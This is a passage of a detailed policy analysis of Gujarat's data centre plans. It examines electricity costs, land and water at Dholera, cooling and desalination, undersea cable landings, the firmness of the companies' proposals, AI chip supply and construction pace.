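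Upgrading existing lines is quicker than building new ones. Ember estimates that better wires, and systems that adjust a line's limit to the weather, can raise a line's capacity by 25 to 50 per cent or more within one to three years. The extra capacity could serve the first phase of a campus while a new line is being built.

### If the lines come and the projects do not

EY's *India’s data centers need policy coherence as much as capacity* warns that poor coordination of power, land and network links could raise costs, create bottlenecks or leave capacity unused. Other electricity consumers would pay for most of the unused lines. India divides the cost of interstate lines among states according to their demand. Gujarat's transmission company recovers the cost of lines within the state through charges that GERC approves.

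If Gujarat spent Rs 15,000 crore on lines and substations for 7.5 GW of data centres, and recovered 15 per cent of that each year to cover interest, maintenance and depreciation, the yearly charge would be Rs 2,250 crore. If no data centres came, this would add about 15 paise to the cost of every unit of electricity consumed in the state, based on consumption in 2024-25.

Unused power contracts could cost more. Under a typical Indian coal contract, the buyer pays a fixed charge whenever the plant is available, even if it takes no electricity. At Rs 3 per unit and 85 per cent availability, the fixed charge on 4,000 MW would be about Rs 8,900 crore a year, or 61 paise per unit across the state. Gujarat would probably not pay this for long, because other demand is growing fast enough to use the plant within a few years. A power line to an empty site in Dholera would be harder to use for something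 else.

The state could protect consumers by asking developers for a deposit before it builds a line, or by charging them for the capacity they reserve whether or not they use it.

### Other consumers' bills

If the data centres are built, they could lower other consumers' bills by sharing the fixed costs of the grid. A campus that buys from its distribution company also pays towards the cross-subsidy for farmers and households. One that uses open access pays less towards it, and one with a captive plant may pay almost nothing. If a new campus gets its power elsewhere, other consumers miss a contribution they might have had, but they don't lose money they already receive, as they do when an existing factory leaves the distribution company.

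A 1 GW campus uses about 2.3 billion units a year between 5 and 11 pm. If the distribution company had to buy all of that at Rs 10 a unit and sell it at Rs 6, it would lose about Rs 910 crore a year, or 6 paise for every unit consumed in Gujarat. For 7.5 GW, the loss would be 47 paise a unit. Higher evening tariffs would recover part of the loss, and batteries or long-term contracts would reduce it.

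Officials have mostly replied with assurances about supply, which do not address who pays. Deputy Chief Minister Sanghavi said at the launch that Gujarat had given its industries a seamless supply for many years, IANS reported. Modhwadia told the Assembly that power availability was one of the state's main advantages. The central power minister, Manohar Lal Khattar, said the government had planned ahead so that energy would not hold back growth, according to Prokerala's *India preparing 300 GW power capacity next year as demand rises*.

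The Gujarat Electricity Regulatory Commission sets banking charges, evening tariffs and standby fees, which are a practical way to recover the cost of keeping power plants ready for data centres that buy most of their electricity elsewhere. The additional surcharge on open access also helps cover this cost, but it lasts less than four years, while a campus may run for decades. After it ends, the standby fee and evening tariff will have to cover more of the cost.

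## Dholera's land, water and internet cables

The state plans about 5 GW of data centres at Dholera, a new industrial city beside the Gulf of Khambhat, with a proposed investment of Rs 5 lakh crore, according to Hindustan Times' *Can Dholera become India's next industrial hub?* (2026). That is about two-thirds of the policy's 7.5 GW target. Akila News reported that companies had proposed 17 GW for the city by early November. Deputy Chief Minister Sanghavi said at the launch that Dholera already had the infrastructure for hyperscale projects, according to IANS. The city has serviced land and a new expressway, but large campuses will also need new transmission lines, links to undersea cables and, if they use evaporative cooling, a lot of water. In early 2025, no undersea cables came ashore in Gujarat.

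### A city in its first phase

Dholera's legal basis is the Gujarat Special Investment Region Act of 2009, which lets the state put a large industrial area under its own planning authority. Dholera is the first industrial site of the Delhi-Mumbai Industrial Corridor, a national programme of manufacturing cities along a freight railway, according to Business Today's *Semiconductor chip push, airport milestone, rising land prices* (2026). The region covers 920 square kilometres, making it more than a third smaller than Delhi, which covers about 1,480. Prokerala reported that Modhwadia told the Assembly Dholera would be three times the size of Delhi.

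Only a small part of the region is ready for buildings. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* published by DSIRDA, the planning authority, environmental clearance came in 2014 and work on the first phase began in 2016. That phase, the "Activation Area", covers 22.54 square kilometres, or about 2.5 per cent of the region. NICDC, the central government's company for industrial corridors, describes it as almost complete, with the main roads and utilities in place. Work on the rest depends on the state approving further town planning schemes.

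Chief Minister Patel reviewed progress during a visit in mid-November. The table is based on two accounts of the visit, Prokerala's *Dholera's urban makeover* (2026) and Webindia123's *Dholera SIR accelerates development as Indias first Semicon City* (2026).

| Project | Position in November 2026 | Target date |
|---|---|---|
| Expressway from Ahmedabad | Open | |
| International airport | Not yet open | End of 2026 |
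| Rail link to Bhimnath, 23 km | In progress | None given |
| Semi-high-speed railway from Ahmedabad, 134 km | Central Cabinet approved it in May, at Rs 20,667 crore | None given |
| Hospital with 200 beds | Under construction | December 2026 |
| Guest house with 42 rooms, and a "tent city" of 50 tents | Nearly complete | "Shortly" |

The airport is already behind schedule. In July the central aviation minister said it was about 80 per cent complete and that he aimed to open it in September or October, according to Prokerala's *Gujarat's Dholera International Airport 80 pc completed* (2026). A few months' delay matters little to a data centre, which mainly needs a good road for delivering transformers and generators.

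Dholera's chip factory is a better test of its utilities. Tata Electronics is building the Rs 91,000 crore plant with the Taiwanese chipmaker PSMC, and India's Ministry of Commerce and Industry (2026) granted it a special economic zone in April. When work began in 2024, the government expected the first chips by December 2026. Webindia123's *Global Partners line up for Tata Electronics' Dholera Fab* (2026) reported that the plant was still under construction on 3 December, although the company's leadership said it was on track to meet its commitments.

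A chip plant needs very pure water and a power supply that almost never fails, so the plant's first year of production will show how far developers can rely on the "dual-grid power" and "assured water supply" that Dholera advertises. The plant will not supply AI processors to the data centres next door, because its most advanced planned process, 28 nanometres, is many generations behind those used to make such chips.

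### Land for data centres

The state had reserved land at Dholera for a "Data Centre Park" by February 2026, five months before it launched the policy, according to Vibes of India's *Dholera Eyes Rs 4 Lakh Crore Data Centre Boom* (2026). The article does not give the park's area or price. Sanghavi promised that officials would show investors the available plots and assign a senior officer to each company.

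NICDC lists a general land price for Dholera of Rs 2,750 per square metre, or Rs 2.75 crore per hectare. At that price, the Rs 500 crore assumed earlier for a 1 GW campus would buy about 180 hectares. The state's planned 5 GW would then take up 900 hectares, or 40 per cent of the Activation Area, which also has to hold the chip plant, a 147-hectare park for its suppliers, and housing. All 17 GW of proposals would need about 3,100 hectares, more than the whole Activation Area. Developers could use less land by building taller data centres, but a large share of the proposals probably depends on land that still lacks an approved town plan.

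### The residents' land

Many residents did not cooperate with land acquisition at Dholera, although Modhwadia told the Assembly that residents and local leaders had recognised the project's potential and cooperated. In a 2015 article in *Dialogues in Human Geography*, the geographer Ayona Datta described local protests as one of the bottlenecks that slowed the project. In December 2015 the Gujarat High Court ordered the state to leave the disputed land as it was while the court considered a challenge from farmers.

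The state already owned part of the site. In October 2015 the cabinet agreed to hand over 28,503 hectares, nearly a third of the region, valued at Rs 600 per square metre, according to DeshGujarat's *Gujarat govt to hand over 28,503 hectares of land for Dholera SIR* (2015). This gave the state a 51 per cent stake in the company developing the city.

The state relied on land pooling for private farmland. The authority combines the farmers' plots, keeps up to half of the land for roads, utilities and sale, and returns the rest as smaller plots with services. An owner gains if the smaller plot is worth more than the original field. Labourers and tenant farmers get no plot because they had no land to contribute. Farmers objected to losing the irrigation they had expected from the Narmada canals.

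Modhwadia recalled that land in the area cost around Rs 1,500 an acre in 2000. NICDC's rate is about Rs 1.1 crore an acre. Part of the difference is inflation and the cost of roads and drains, but owners who kept their land have probably gained far more than those who sold early. The state will need more farmland if it extends the city beyond the Activation Area, so the disputes could return while data centre developers are waiting for their plots.

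### Flooding, salt and heat

Dholera lies on a flat coastal plain a few metres above sea level. The Gulf of Khambhat has some of the highest tides in the world, with a range of about 10 metres near Bhavnagar, the nearest large port. Monsoon rain drains slowly across the plain, and high tides can slow it further by holding back the rivers. Rising seas will make drainage harder during the decades when the state pays the subsidies.

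Developers can protect their buildings with raised ground, embankments and pumps. The policy's building rules also allow generators and transformers on upper floors, above floodwater. Road access is harder to protect. A campus running on generators needs constant diesel deliveries, so a flooded road could become a serious problem within a day or two of a power failure.

The ground is also salty. In June, Modhwadia visited a planting project meant to tackle the area's "challenging saline terrain", according to IANS's *Gujarat minister reviews Dholera green belt project, semiconductor plant progress* (2026). Salt in the soil corrodes the steel in foundations, and salty air does the same to cooling coils and electrical contacts. Coatings and air filters slow the damage but add to the cost. Much of the groundwater is also salty, so wells are of little use for cooling.

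Heat affects the choice of cooling system. Ahmedabad reached 48°C in May 2016. A system that cools with outside air must keep working on afternoons that hot, when it is least efficient and uses the most electricity.

### How cooling trades water for electricity

Evaporation removes heat with very little electricity. A litre of water absorbs about 0.68 kilowatt-hours of heat as it evaporates, so a cooling tower needs about 1.5 litres for each kilowatt-hour of electricity that the site turns into heat. In practice it needs somewhat more, because minerals build up in the water and operators have to drain some of it off.

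The dry alternative blows outside air over coils filled with warm liquid, and refrigeration compressors help when the air is too hot. This uses almost no water but more electricity.

The central government expects new data centres to use very little fresh water. In Business Standard's *Govt assuages concerns over impact on water supplies amid data centre surge* (2026), a senior official called the fear that data centres will drain local supplies "flawed". He said modern sites use closed loops, air cooling and liquid piped directly to the chips, which reduce daily water demand to near zero.

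That is true only if the last stage of cooling is dry. Liquid piped to the chips carries heat to another part of the building, but the heat must still get outside. If it leaves through a cooling tower, the site evaporates water even if the inner loop is sealed. Liquid cooling still makes a dry system easier to run, because the liquid can leave the chips hot enough for outside air to cool it for much of the year.

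Developers in India are choosing both methods. AdaniConneX will use air cooling at its campuses of about 1 GW with Google in Visakhapatnam, on the east coast, according to The New Indian Express' *AdaniConneX's Vizag data centres to use air cooling, cut freshwater consumption* (2026). In Gujarat, Reliance and Meta plan to use desalinated seawater to cool a 168 MW data centre at Jamnagar, according to Deccan Chronicle's *RIL, Meta Partner to Develop 168 MW AI Enabled Data Centre* (2026).

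At Dholera's prices, evaporative cooling looks cheaper than dry cooling. Suppose dry cooling raises the PUE of a 1 GW campus from 1.3 to 1.4 and saves 20 million litres of water a day. The campus would use 0.7 billion more units of electricity a year, costing Rs 350 crore after the state's subsidy and duty refund. The water saved would cost about Rs 52 crore a year at NICDC's rate of Rs 71 per kilolitre (1,000 litres). Without the state's electricity support, the extra power would cost about Rs 480 crore, so the policy narrows the gap between the two methods.

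Dry cooling also moves some of the water use to power stations. If an inland coal plant supplied all the extra electricity and used 3 litres per unit, it would consume nearly 6 million litres a day. That is much less than the 20 million litres saved at the campus, and a coastal plant cooled with seawater would use far less fresh water.

### What the desalination subsidy implies

The state will pay 20 per cent of the cost of a data centre's own desalination plant, excluding land, up to Rs 2 crore per MLD (million litres a day), according to Dasgupta and colleagues. It supports up to 20 MLD for a one-gigawatt data centre and adjusts that limit in proportion for other sizes.

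At 80 per cent of full load, the computers in a 1 GW campus use about 19.2 million units of electricity a day. The 20 MLD limit therefore allows slightly more than 1 litre of water per unit the computers use. At the same rate, the limit for the full 7.5 GW would be 150 MLD, enough for about 1.1 million people at India's urban planning norm of 135 litres per person per day.

Large cloud companies report using much less water. Microsoft's data centres averaged 0.30 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing electricity in its 2024 financial year, and Amazon's averaged 0.15 litres in 2024.

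| Cooling | Litres per unit of computing electricity | 1 GW campus (MLD) | 7.5 GW (MLD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Amazon's 2024 average | 0.15 | 3 | 22 |
| Microsoft's 2024 average | 0.30 | 6 | 43 |
| The policy's subsidy limit | 1.04 | 20 | 150 |
| Evaporation for all the heat | 1.95 | 37 | 280 |

The company averages include many sites in cool climates, where outside air provides most of the cooling, so Gujarat's campuses could easily use more. Microsoft's sites in the Arizona desert use well over 1 litre per unit. The state's limit is reasonable for a hot place if operators combine evaporation with some dry cooling. A campus that removes all its heat by evaporating water would exceed the limit, while a mostly dry one would need far less.

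The subsidy is small. At Rs 2 crore per MLD, a 1 GW campus can receive at most Rs 40 crore, and 7.5 GW of campuses at most Rs 300 crore. The subsidy's two limits are equal when a plant costs Rs 10 crore per MLD, about the cost of the 150 MLD plant at Nemmeli, near Chennai. A 20 MLD plant would probably cost more per MLD because it is smaller. At Rs 12 crore per MLD, it would cost Rs 240 crore, and the state would cover a sixth of that.

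Spread over 20 years at full output, Rs 40 crore comes to less than Rs 3 per kilolitre. That is unlikely to persuade a developer to desalinate seawater if the city offers treated water at Rs 71 per kilolitre, and even less likely if it offers recycled water at NICDC's rate of Rs 25. But the supply of recycled water depends on having enough sewage and industrial waste water to treat. Dholera is still at an early stage of construction, with its first guest house unfinished, and at 100 litres of sewage per person a day, supplying one 1 GW campus would take a city of 200,000 people.

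Sharing one large plant among several campuses would lower the cost of desalination. The subsidy is for "captive" plants that a data centre sets up, so developers would need to confirm that a shared plant qualifies.

### Whether desalination is compulsory

The policy almost certainly encourages desalination but does not require it. W.Media, citing Outlook Business, reported however that developers must get their water from desalination plants they build themselves. Outlook India wrote in one passage that the state expects new sites to rely on desalinated water, and in another that the policy encourages them to.

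The investor summaries clearly indicate that the policy encourages developers to build desalination plants but does not require it. Dasgupta and colleagues write that a data centre "shall ensure" its 51 per cent of green electricity, but list no similar duty for water. Indian Infrastructure describes the desalination support as "available", and India Briefing says developers who build plants "may receive" it. The state's promise of an uninterrupted water supply would also make little sense if every developer had to produce its own.

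The High-Powered Committee could still make desalination a condition of approving a particular project. It would have good reason to do so at Dholera, where several campuses may draw water from the same network.

### Farmers, electricity and brine

Sanghavi said at the launch that the state would not simply supply data centres by "diverting water meant for other industries or for farmers", and that it had emphasised desalination. If desalination is voluntary, keeping this assurance depends on developers choosing desalination or the state finding another source of water.

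The Narmada canals supply both farms and much of the piped water in this part of Gujarat. Taking 150 million litres a day from them would use about 55 million cubic metres a year, roughly 0.5 per cent of Gujarat's share of the river. That much water could irrigate about 11,000 hectares at 5,000 cubic metres per hectare, so the loss would be large for any district that bore all of it, though small for the state.

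The conflict would be worst in a dry year. The state has promised data centres water 24 hours a day, but the published summaries include no equivalent guarantee for farmers. The state could make Sanghavi's assurance more reliable by limiting each campus's use of canal water and publishing the amounts.

Desalination uses little electricity compared with a data centre, and far less than evaporative cooling saves. Modern plants push seawater through fine membranes, a process called reverse osmosis, and use 3 to 4 units of electricity per kilolitre. At 4 units, a 20 MLD plant would use about 29 million units a year, or 0.3 per cent of the campus's electricity consumption.

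Brine disposal is the harder problem. A reverse osmosis plant turns about 40 to 45 per cent of its seawater intake into fresh water, and the rest comes out nearly twice as salty. A 20 MLD plant would discharge around 27 MLD of brine, and plants serving 7.5 GW of data centres would discharge around 200 MLD. Brine is denser than seawater, so it can settle on the seabed and harm the animals there unless the outlet dilutes it quickly.

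The strong tides near Dholera would help disperse brine from a desalination plant, but they also keep the gulf full of silt, which clogs membranes. The plant would need extensive filtering before the reverse osmosis stage, and long pipes across the mudflats to reach deep water.

### Why data centres need undersea cables

Most communication between continents travels through fibre-optic cables on the seabed, which connect to networks on land at landing stations. A data centre that serves only Indian customers can manage with land fibre, but foreign tenants attracted by the central government's tax holiday will need plenty of international cable capacity.

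India has little undersea cable capacity for a country of its size, and most of it is in Mumbai. Nearly 95 per cent of the country's data traffic to Europe, Africa and West Asia goes through cables that land along six kilometres of coast near Versova in Mumbai, according to Free Press Journal's *95% of India's International Data Passes Through One Mumbai Beach*. Chennai is the other main hub. Sen (2026), in *#178 India's internet has a shelf life*, counts 18 cables in India out of about 600 worldwide. Eleven of the 18 will approach the end of their working lives within five years, and Sen lists only four new ones due by 2029. At least three of those, India Europe Xpress, Raman and SeaMeWe-6, are planned to land in Mumbai.

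A landing station in Gujarat would give the whole country a backup if cables near the Mumbai coast were damaged. But cables from Gujarat to Europe would probably still pass through the Red Sea, where cable damage disrupted traffic in 2024 and 2025. Business Standard's *An oceanic task* (2026) calls for India to do more to secure its cables.

### Training AI and answering users

Distance matters much less for training an AI model than for some of the services that use one. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange results over short links inside the campus. The outside connection carries the training data in and the finished model out. Moving a petabyte (a million gigabytes) over a link of 100 gigabits per second takes about 22 hours, so an extra tenth of a second of delay due to distance makes no difference.

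Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in fibre. If the cable route between India and a customer in Europe is 10,000 km long, each request and its reply spend at least 100 milliseconds in transit. That delay is awkward for online games or financial trading, and noticeable in a voice conversation. It matters less for a written answer that a model takes several seconds to produce, or for a long task that an AI agent carries out alone.

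A 550 km land route from Dholera to the cables in Mumbai would add 5 to 6 milliseconds to a round trip, so a campus at Dholera can serve foreign users almost as quickly as one in Mumbai. The main benefits of a local landing station would be more capacity, lower charges for carrying data to the coast and a separate route if the Mumbai connection fails.

### Gujarat's plans for landing stations

Modhwadia told the Assembly in September that the state would develop cable landing stations under a separate policy. He suggested Diu or Chorwad as landing sites to serve data centres in GIFT City, and said the state was also considering Porbandar, Surat and Dholera. Prokerala's account of his statement gives no dates, cable companies or budget.

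Chorwad and Porbandar face the open Arabian Sea, which makes it easier to bring a cable ashore. Diu also faces the open sea, but it belongs to a centrally administered union territory, so Gujarat's policy would not apply there. Dholera and Surat are closer to the planned campuses or to large cities, but a cable to either would have to pass through the Gulf of Khambhat or its approaches, where strong currents move the seabed and can expose buried cables. The state would probably do better to land cables on the open coast and run fibre about 250 km overland to Dholera.

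Permits for a landing station could take a long time. Sen cites Aruna Sundararajan, who told the BBC that a station can require around 50 clearances from at least 16 ministries. A state policy can speed up land allocation and coastal permits from the state's own departments, but most of those ministries belong to the central government.

Cable construction takes years as well. In Visakhapatnam, where a landing station project is already under way, Microsoft and the network company Lightstorm expect to open their cable to Singapore by the end of 2029, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AP Secures Major Digital Project; Cable Landing Station At Vizag* (2026). Gujarat was still choosing among sites in September 2026, so its first cable may well arrive later. Until then, campuses at Dholera can lease fibre to Mumbai, preferably along two separate routes so that digging damage to one does not disconnect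 them.

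## Who has applied, and how firm the projects are

Companies have proposed more than three times as much data centre capacity in Gujarat as the state plans to subsidise, but only one of the named projects has a publicly known customer. Reliance has agreed to build a 168 MW data centre at Jamnagar for Meta. That is about 2 per cent of the policy's 7.5 GW target. No company appears to have announced an in-principle approval under the policy by early December 2026.

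### How the total grew

At the launch on 9 July, Sanghavi said the policy had already generated demand for nearly double its 7.5 GW target, according to IANS's *Dy CM Sanghavi contrasts Gujarat's data centre ambitions* (2026). He cited "request letters" that leading companies had sent the state. Modhwadia seems to have been more cautious, speaking of proposals that would take capacity to 10 GW, according to W.Media.

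| Date in 2026 | Capacity proposed | Projects | Investment (Rs lakh crore) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | Nearly 15 GW | Not given | Not given |
| 11 September | About 17 GW | 19, from 17 parties | Over 17 |
| Early November | About 24 GW | 27 | Over 23 |
| Early November, Dholera only | 17 GW | 19 | Over 18 |

The September figures come from Modhwadia's statement to the Assembly, as Prokerala reported it. The November figures come from Akila News, which credits The Times of India.

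September's total for the whole state, 19 projects and 17 GW, is the same as November's total for Dholera alone. This may be a coincidence, but if the minister's list covered only Dholera, much of the apparent 7 GW growth in two months came from adding the rest of the state.

It is also unclear whether the companies have submitted anything more detailed since July. Officials and newspapers mentioned request letters in July, expressions of interest in September and proposals in November, but these could be much the same documents.

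The 7.5 GW limit would cover 31 per cent of the capacity proposed by November. The state plans about 5 GW at Dholera, according to Hindustan Times. That is 29 per cent of what companies want to build there, and they would have to move, delay or drop the other 12 GW.

### From interest to construction

An expression of interest costs a company very little. A data centre that will actually open has usually gone through most of these steps:

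1. The company submits an expression of interest, which it can drop at any time.
2. The company and the state sign a memorandum of understanding. This records what each side intends, and normally binds neither.
3. The state gives in-principle approval, which starts several of the subsidy periods.
4. The company secures land, environmental clearance and a power connection.
5. A customer signs a lease, often for ten years or more.
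6. Banks and investors commit the money.
7. Builders start work.

Developers find customers at different stages. Reliance, for example, found its customer before the policy existed. But a developer that needs loans will usually struggle to get them without a signed customer, because the customer's rent repays the debt. At the rate the state's targets imply, a 1 GW campus costs about Rs 80,000 crore to build. Even if banks lent 70 per cent of that, the developer would have to find Rs 24,000 crore itself.

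The fourth step involves several offices. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that different Indian authorities usually handle environmental clearances, land conversion and grid connections, often with little coordination. Even with Gujarat's single window, a company could have its land and approval years before it gets a power line.

| Project | Size | Customer | Date | Furthest step publicly known |
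|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance, Jamnagar | 168 MW in the first phase | Meta | Mid-2028 | Customer signed |
| L&T Vyoma, Dholera | 250 MW | None named | 2028, start or opening | Memorandum signed |
| Adani, Dholera | Perhaps 3 GW | None named | None given | Proposal |
| Yotta and Sharjah, GIFT City | Not given | None named | None given | Plan |
| Hypervault, Welspun, Torrent Power and UPL | Not given | None named | None given | Proposals |

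Any of these projects would need in-principle approval to receive the policy's subsidies.

### Reliance and Meta at Jamnagar

Reliance and Meta announced their agreement in June 2026, a month before the policy. They said in a joint statement that Reliance would deliver the 168 MW within two years, with an option to expand. Reliance will design, build and run the site, and Meta will lease capacity for its own global business. Knight Frank's market update already lists Jamnagar as a new data centre corridor.

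The lease makes this project much firmer than the others. Meta will also pay the full cost of the site's power and water, according to *Meta strikes its first India data-centre deal with Reliance* (Constantin, 2026). Reliance therefore carries little risk from rising electricity prices, which should make the project easier to finance.

Meta's agreement covers about a sixth of the 1 GW campus that Reliance announced at Jamnagar in 2025. Meta has an option to expand but has not committed to it, so Reliance still needs a firm customer for the rest.

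The first phase meets the policy's 150 MW minimum if the companies' 168 MW figure refers to IT load. If it refers to the power drawn by the whole site, the IT load would be about 129 MW at a PUE of 1.3, and Reliance would need approval for a larger project.

Green electricity should be less of an obstacle, since the companies say the site will run on renewable energy. Meta is also backing nearly 1 GW of renewable projects in India with two energy companies, CleanMax and Fourth Partner Energy. It announced those projects separately, and the joint statement does not assign their output to Jamnagar. If they were all solar farms running at 25 per cent of capacity, they would produce about 2.2 billion units a year. A data centre with 168 MW of IT load would use about 1.5 billion units a year on the assumptions in the standard example.

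Reliance has a reason to seek approval quickly, because spending before approval does not count towards the subsidies and it cannot delay its orders for long if it must deliver in mid-2028. The approval date matters less for the electricity subsidy, which starts when the data centre opens. At Re 1 per unit, that subsidy would be worth about Rs 153 crore a year. Since Meta pays for the power, the lease would have to settle which company keeps the money.

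Reliance is among the companies that had submitted proposals by November, but Akila News does not give the sites or sizes. The Meta project may therefore not be one of the 27.

### Adani at Dholera

The largest plan linked to a named company is also one of the vaguest. In February 2026, five months before the launch, Vibes of India cited unnamed state officials as saying that the Adani Group was likely to commit Rs 3 lakh crore to a data centre at Dholera "over a period of time". The officials expected other companies to bring the city's total to more than Rs 4 lakh crore. By November, proposals for Dholera added up to more than four times that.

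Dholera's proposals average about Rs 1 lakh crore per gigawatt. At that rate, Rs 3 lakh crore would pay for roughly 3 GW, and one group would account for 40 per cent of the policy's limit and more than half of the capacity planned for Dholera.

Adani Infra, an Adani Group company, had submitted a proposal in Gujarat by November. The project's size is not public, nor is any customer or opening date. Vibes of India reported that the state was ready to offer large investors customised incentives, so the project might not rely on the policy's standard terms.

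The group's existing data centre business is small by comparison. Its joint venture AdaniConneX has one operating site, in Chennai, and is building in Mumbai, Pune and Hyderabad, according to Business Standard's *Adani firm gets approval for ₹1.04 trillion Odisha data centre park* (2026).

The same article casts some doubt on how formal the Dholera plan was by September. Official sources in the eastern state of Odisha told the newspaper that Adani's Rs 1.04 lakh crore project there was the second-largest data centre investment an Indian conglomerate had proposed, after a Rs 1.08 lakh crore Reliance project in Andhra Pradesh. A formal proposal of Rs 3 lakh crore at Dholera would have been larger than both. But the officials may have left out Gujarat's applications, which the state has not published.

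### L&T Vyoma at Dholera

L&T Vyoma's 250 MW campus has a signed memorandum, a site in Dholera and an estimated cost of Rs 25,000 crore. Sources disagree about its timetable. DeshGujarat, citing an official statement, reported that "commencement of development" was proposed for 2028, but IANS's *Gujarat signs MoU for 250 MW green AI-ready data centre* (2026) reported that the campus was expected to be operational by 2028.

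DeshGujarat's version is more likely to be right. It follows the official wording closely, and when the company signed in February, it still had to study whether the land and infrastructure were suitable. It would choose the final design and phases only after that study. If construction begins in 2028 and takes the usual 18 to 24 months, the first building will open in 2029 or 2030.

The memorandum is a statement of mutual intent, and any further cooperation depends on definitive agreements and regulatory approvals. It refers to the old IT/ITeS policy, whose subsidies are much smaller, but L&T was among the companies with proposals in November, which suggests that it now wants the new subsidies. The 250 MW campus is well above the minimum size, if that figure is its IT load.

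### Yotta, and the companies with only a name on the list

Modhwadia told the Assembly in September that the state had made plans for GIFT City about six months earlier with Yotta, a Mumbai data centre company, and the government of Sharjah, one of the United Arab Emirates. Prokerala's account gives no size, cost or date for the project. It would need at least 150 MW of IT load to qualify for the policy, which is a lot for a compact financial district where banks and exchanges are the obvious local customers.

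Akila News names four more applicants without describing their projects. They come from quite different businesses:

- Hypervault, which the newspaper spells "Hypervolt", is the data centre company of Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest IT services firm. OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to become its first customer, starting with 100 MW, but the announcement did not place that capacity in Gujarat.
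- Welspun is an industrial group known for textiles and steel pipes, with large factories in Gujarat.
- Torrent Power already distributes electricity at Dholera, so it could supply its own campus or other developers' campuses.
- UPL makes pesticides and other farm chemicals.

Welspun and UPL could offer land, finance and experience with large construction projects, but they would probably need a partner to run a data centre. The policy allows this because it accepts any legal entity as an applicant. The 2025 call for data centres required each applicant's core business to be information technology, which UPL could hardly have met.

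All seven companies on the newspaper's list are Indian. Modhwadia said international companies had also applied, but he did not name any in Prokerala's account.

### The same companies in other states

Gujarat's 24 GW may include projects that will be built elsewhere. A company planning one campus can ask several states for terms and build in the one that makes the best offer. Each state can announce the full investment before the company chooses, so national totals that add up the states' announcements can count the same campus more than once.

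The public record shows the same companies planning large projects in several states, but it does not show that any one of Gujarat's proposals duplicates a project elsewhere. Adani's plans in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, for example, have their own sites. Together with the Rs 3 lakh crore reported for Dholera, they come to more than Rs 5.4 lakh crore:

| Adani project | Reported investment (Rs lakh crore) | Land | Customer |
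|---|---|---|---|
| Visakhapatnam, Andhra Pradesh | 1.4 | 601 acres | Google |
| Naraj, Odisha, 1 GW | 1.04 | About 250 acres earmarked | None named |
| Dholera, Gujarat | 3 | None reported | None named |

The Dholera project is less firm than Google's project in Andhra Pradesh or the one in Odisha. Andhra Pradesh raised the Google project's land allotment from 480 to 601.4 acres across three sites, with Adani Infra as the notified partner of a Google company, according to Inshorts' *Andhra govt allots 601 acres of land to Adani Infra*. Odisha has approved its project and set aside land, but no customer is known.

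Even if all three are separate projects, they compete for the same group's money, engineers and customers. Adani said in February that it would invest US$100 billion in data centres across India by 2035. The Dholera plan would take nearly a third of that. The plan is more plausible as a ten-year ambition than as spending within the policy's three-year approval window.

Double counting could also happen within Gujarat. A campus may involve a developer, a power company and an operator, and each could submit its own proposal before they agree to work together. Torrent Power's application makes this possible at Dholera. The state could resolve this by publishing each proposal's applicant, site and size.

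### Who will rent the capacity

A KPMG forecast suggests that customers will be harder to find than developers. KPMG expects the Indian data centre market to grow from about Rs 14,000 crore in 2025-26 to Rs 61,000 crore in 2029-30. If developers need yearly rent equal to 15 per cent of their construction costs, the Rs 6 lakh crore of investment that Gujarat expects would require Rs 90,000 crore of rent a year, about one and a half times KPMG's 2029-30 forecast for the whole country. The Rs 23 lakh crore of proposals would require nearly Rs 3.5 lakh crore a year.

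This comparison is a little harsh, because many of Gujarat's campuses would open after 2030 and KPMG may be underestimating demand for AI. The Meta agreement also shows that a foreign company will rent space in Gujarat for its global operations, but filling the 7.5 GW would take about 45 agreements of that size.

Few companies can rent a gigawatt of data centre capacity, and most of them are American cloud and AI companies that are also building in the United States. A developer at Dholera has to persuade one of them that the campus will be ready on time. Lenders might finance a 20 MW building before it has tenants, but they are unlikely to do so for a campus costing Rs 80,000 crore.

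### AI chips

A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell processors, a common type in recent AI data centres, draws about 130 kW. At that rate, a gigawatt of IT load would be enough for about 550,000 processors. Filling 7.5 GW would take more than 4 million, and the 24 GW of proposals would take about 13 million.

The developers' investment figures are enough to cover very few of these chips. If the chips cost twice as much as the rest of the campus, as in the earlier example, those for 7.5 GW would cost another Rs 12 lakh crore. A large tenant such as Meta can buy its own chips and choose which of its sites gets them. But if the tenant is a foreign cloud company using the tax holiday, an Indian company would have to raise the money for the chips too.

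The supply of chips also depends on US export rules. In January 2025, the US government issued a rule that would have limited exports of advanced AI chips to India. It scrapped the rule in May, before the limits took effect. A future US administration could introduce another such rule during the eight years that developers have to invest.

Developers can reduce this risk by building in phases and ordering chips for each phase once a tenant has signed. They have to do much of this anyway, because chips bought years before the building is ready would be out of date.

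### How fast developers can build

India has been adding data centre capacity far more slowly than Gujarat's proposals would require. KPMG puts the country's capacity at about 1.9 GW in 2025-26, more than three times the 2018-19 level, which works out to an average increase of roughly 0.2 GW a year. KPMG expects about 4.5 GW more over the next five years, or 0.9 GW a year.

| | GW a year |
|---|---|
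| India's average, 2018-19 to 2025-26 | About 0.2 |
| India's seven main markets in 2025 | 0.37 |
| KPMG's pipeline for India over five years | 0.9 |
| Gujarat's 7.5 GW, built over eight years | 0.94 |
| Gujarat's 24 GW of proposals, built over eight years | 3 |

To reach 7.5 GW in eight years, Gujarat alone would have to match KPMG's pipeline for the whole country. The state's 24 GW of proposals are more than five times that pipeline. Even the nearly 15 GW that Sanghavi claimed in July, the month KPMG published its estimate, was more than three times the pipeline. The proposals therefore probably include many projects that no consultant would count yet.

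Construction itself has gone much faster at some sites in the United States. In Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe began work in June 2024 on a campus that OpenAI now uses. The first servers were running about 15 months later, and Crusoe planned to complete all 1.2 GW in mid-2026. Elon Musk's xAI opened the first stage of its Memphis data centre in 122 days by using an empty factory.

Both projects had a well-funded user from an early stage, and both installed gas turbines to depend less on new grid connections. The policy would let a developer in Gujarat use gas for up to 49 per cent of its electricity, but imported gas is expensive in India. A campus that relied on the grid would have to wait for its transmission line.

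Reliance's plan to build 168 MW in two years is a reasonable test of what Gujarat can do. That pace is slower than the American examples but about normal for a large building in India. If Reliance delivers in mid-2028, other tenants will have a working data centre to inspect. A long delay would be a bad sign for the projects at Dholera, because Reliance's site has a customer, an experienced owner and the company's own industrial complex next door.

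### What became of earlier pledges

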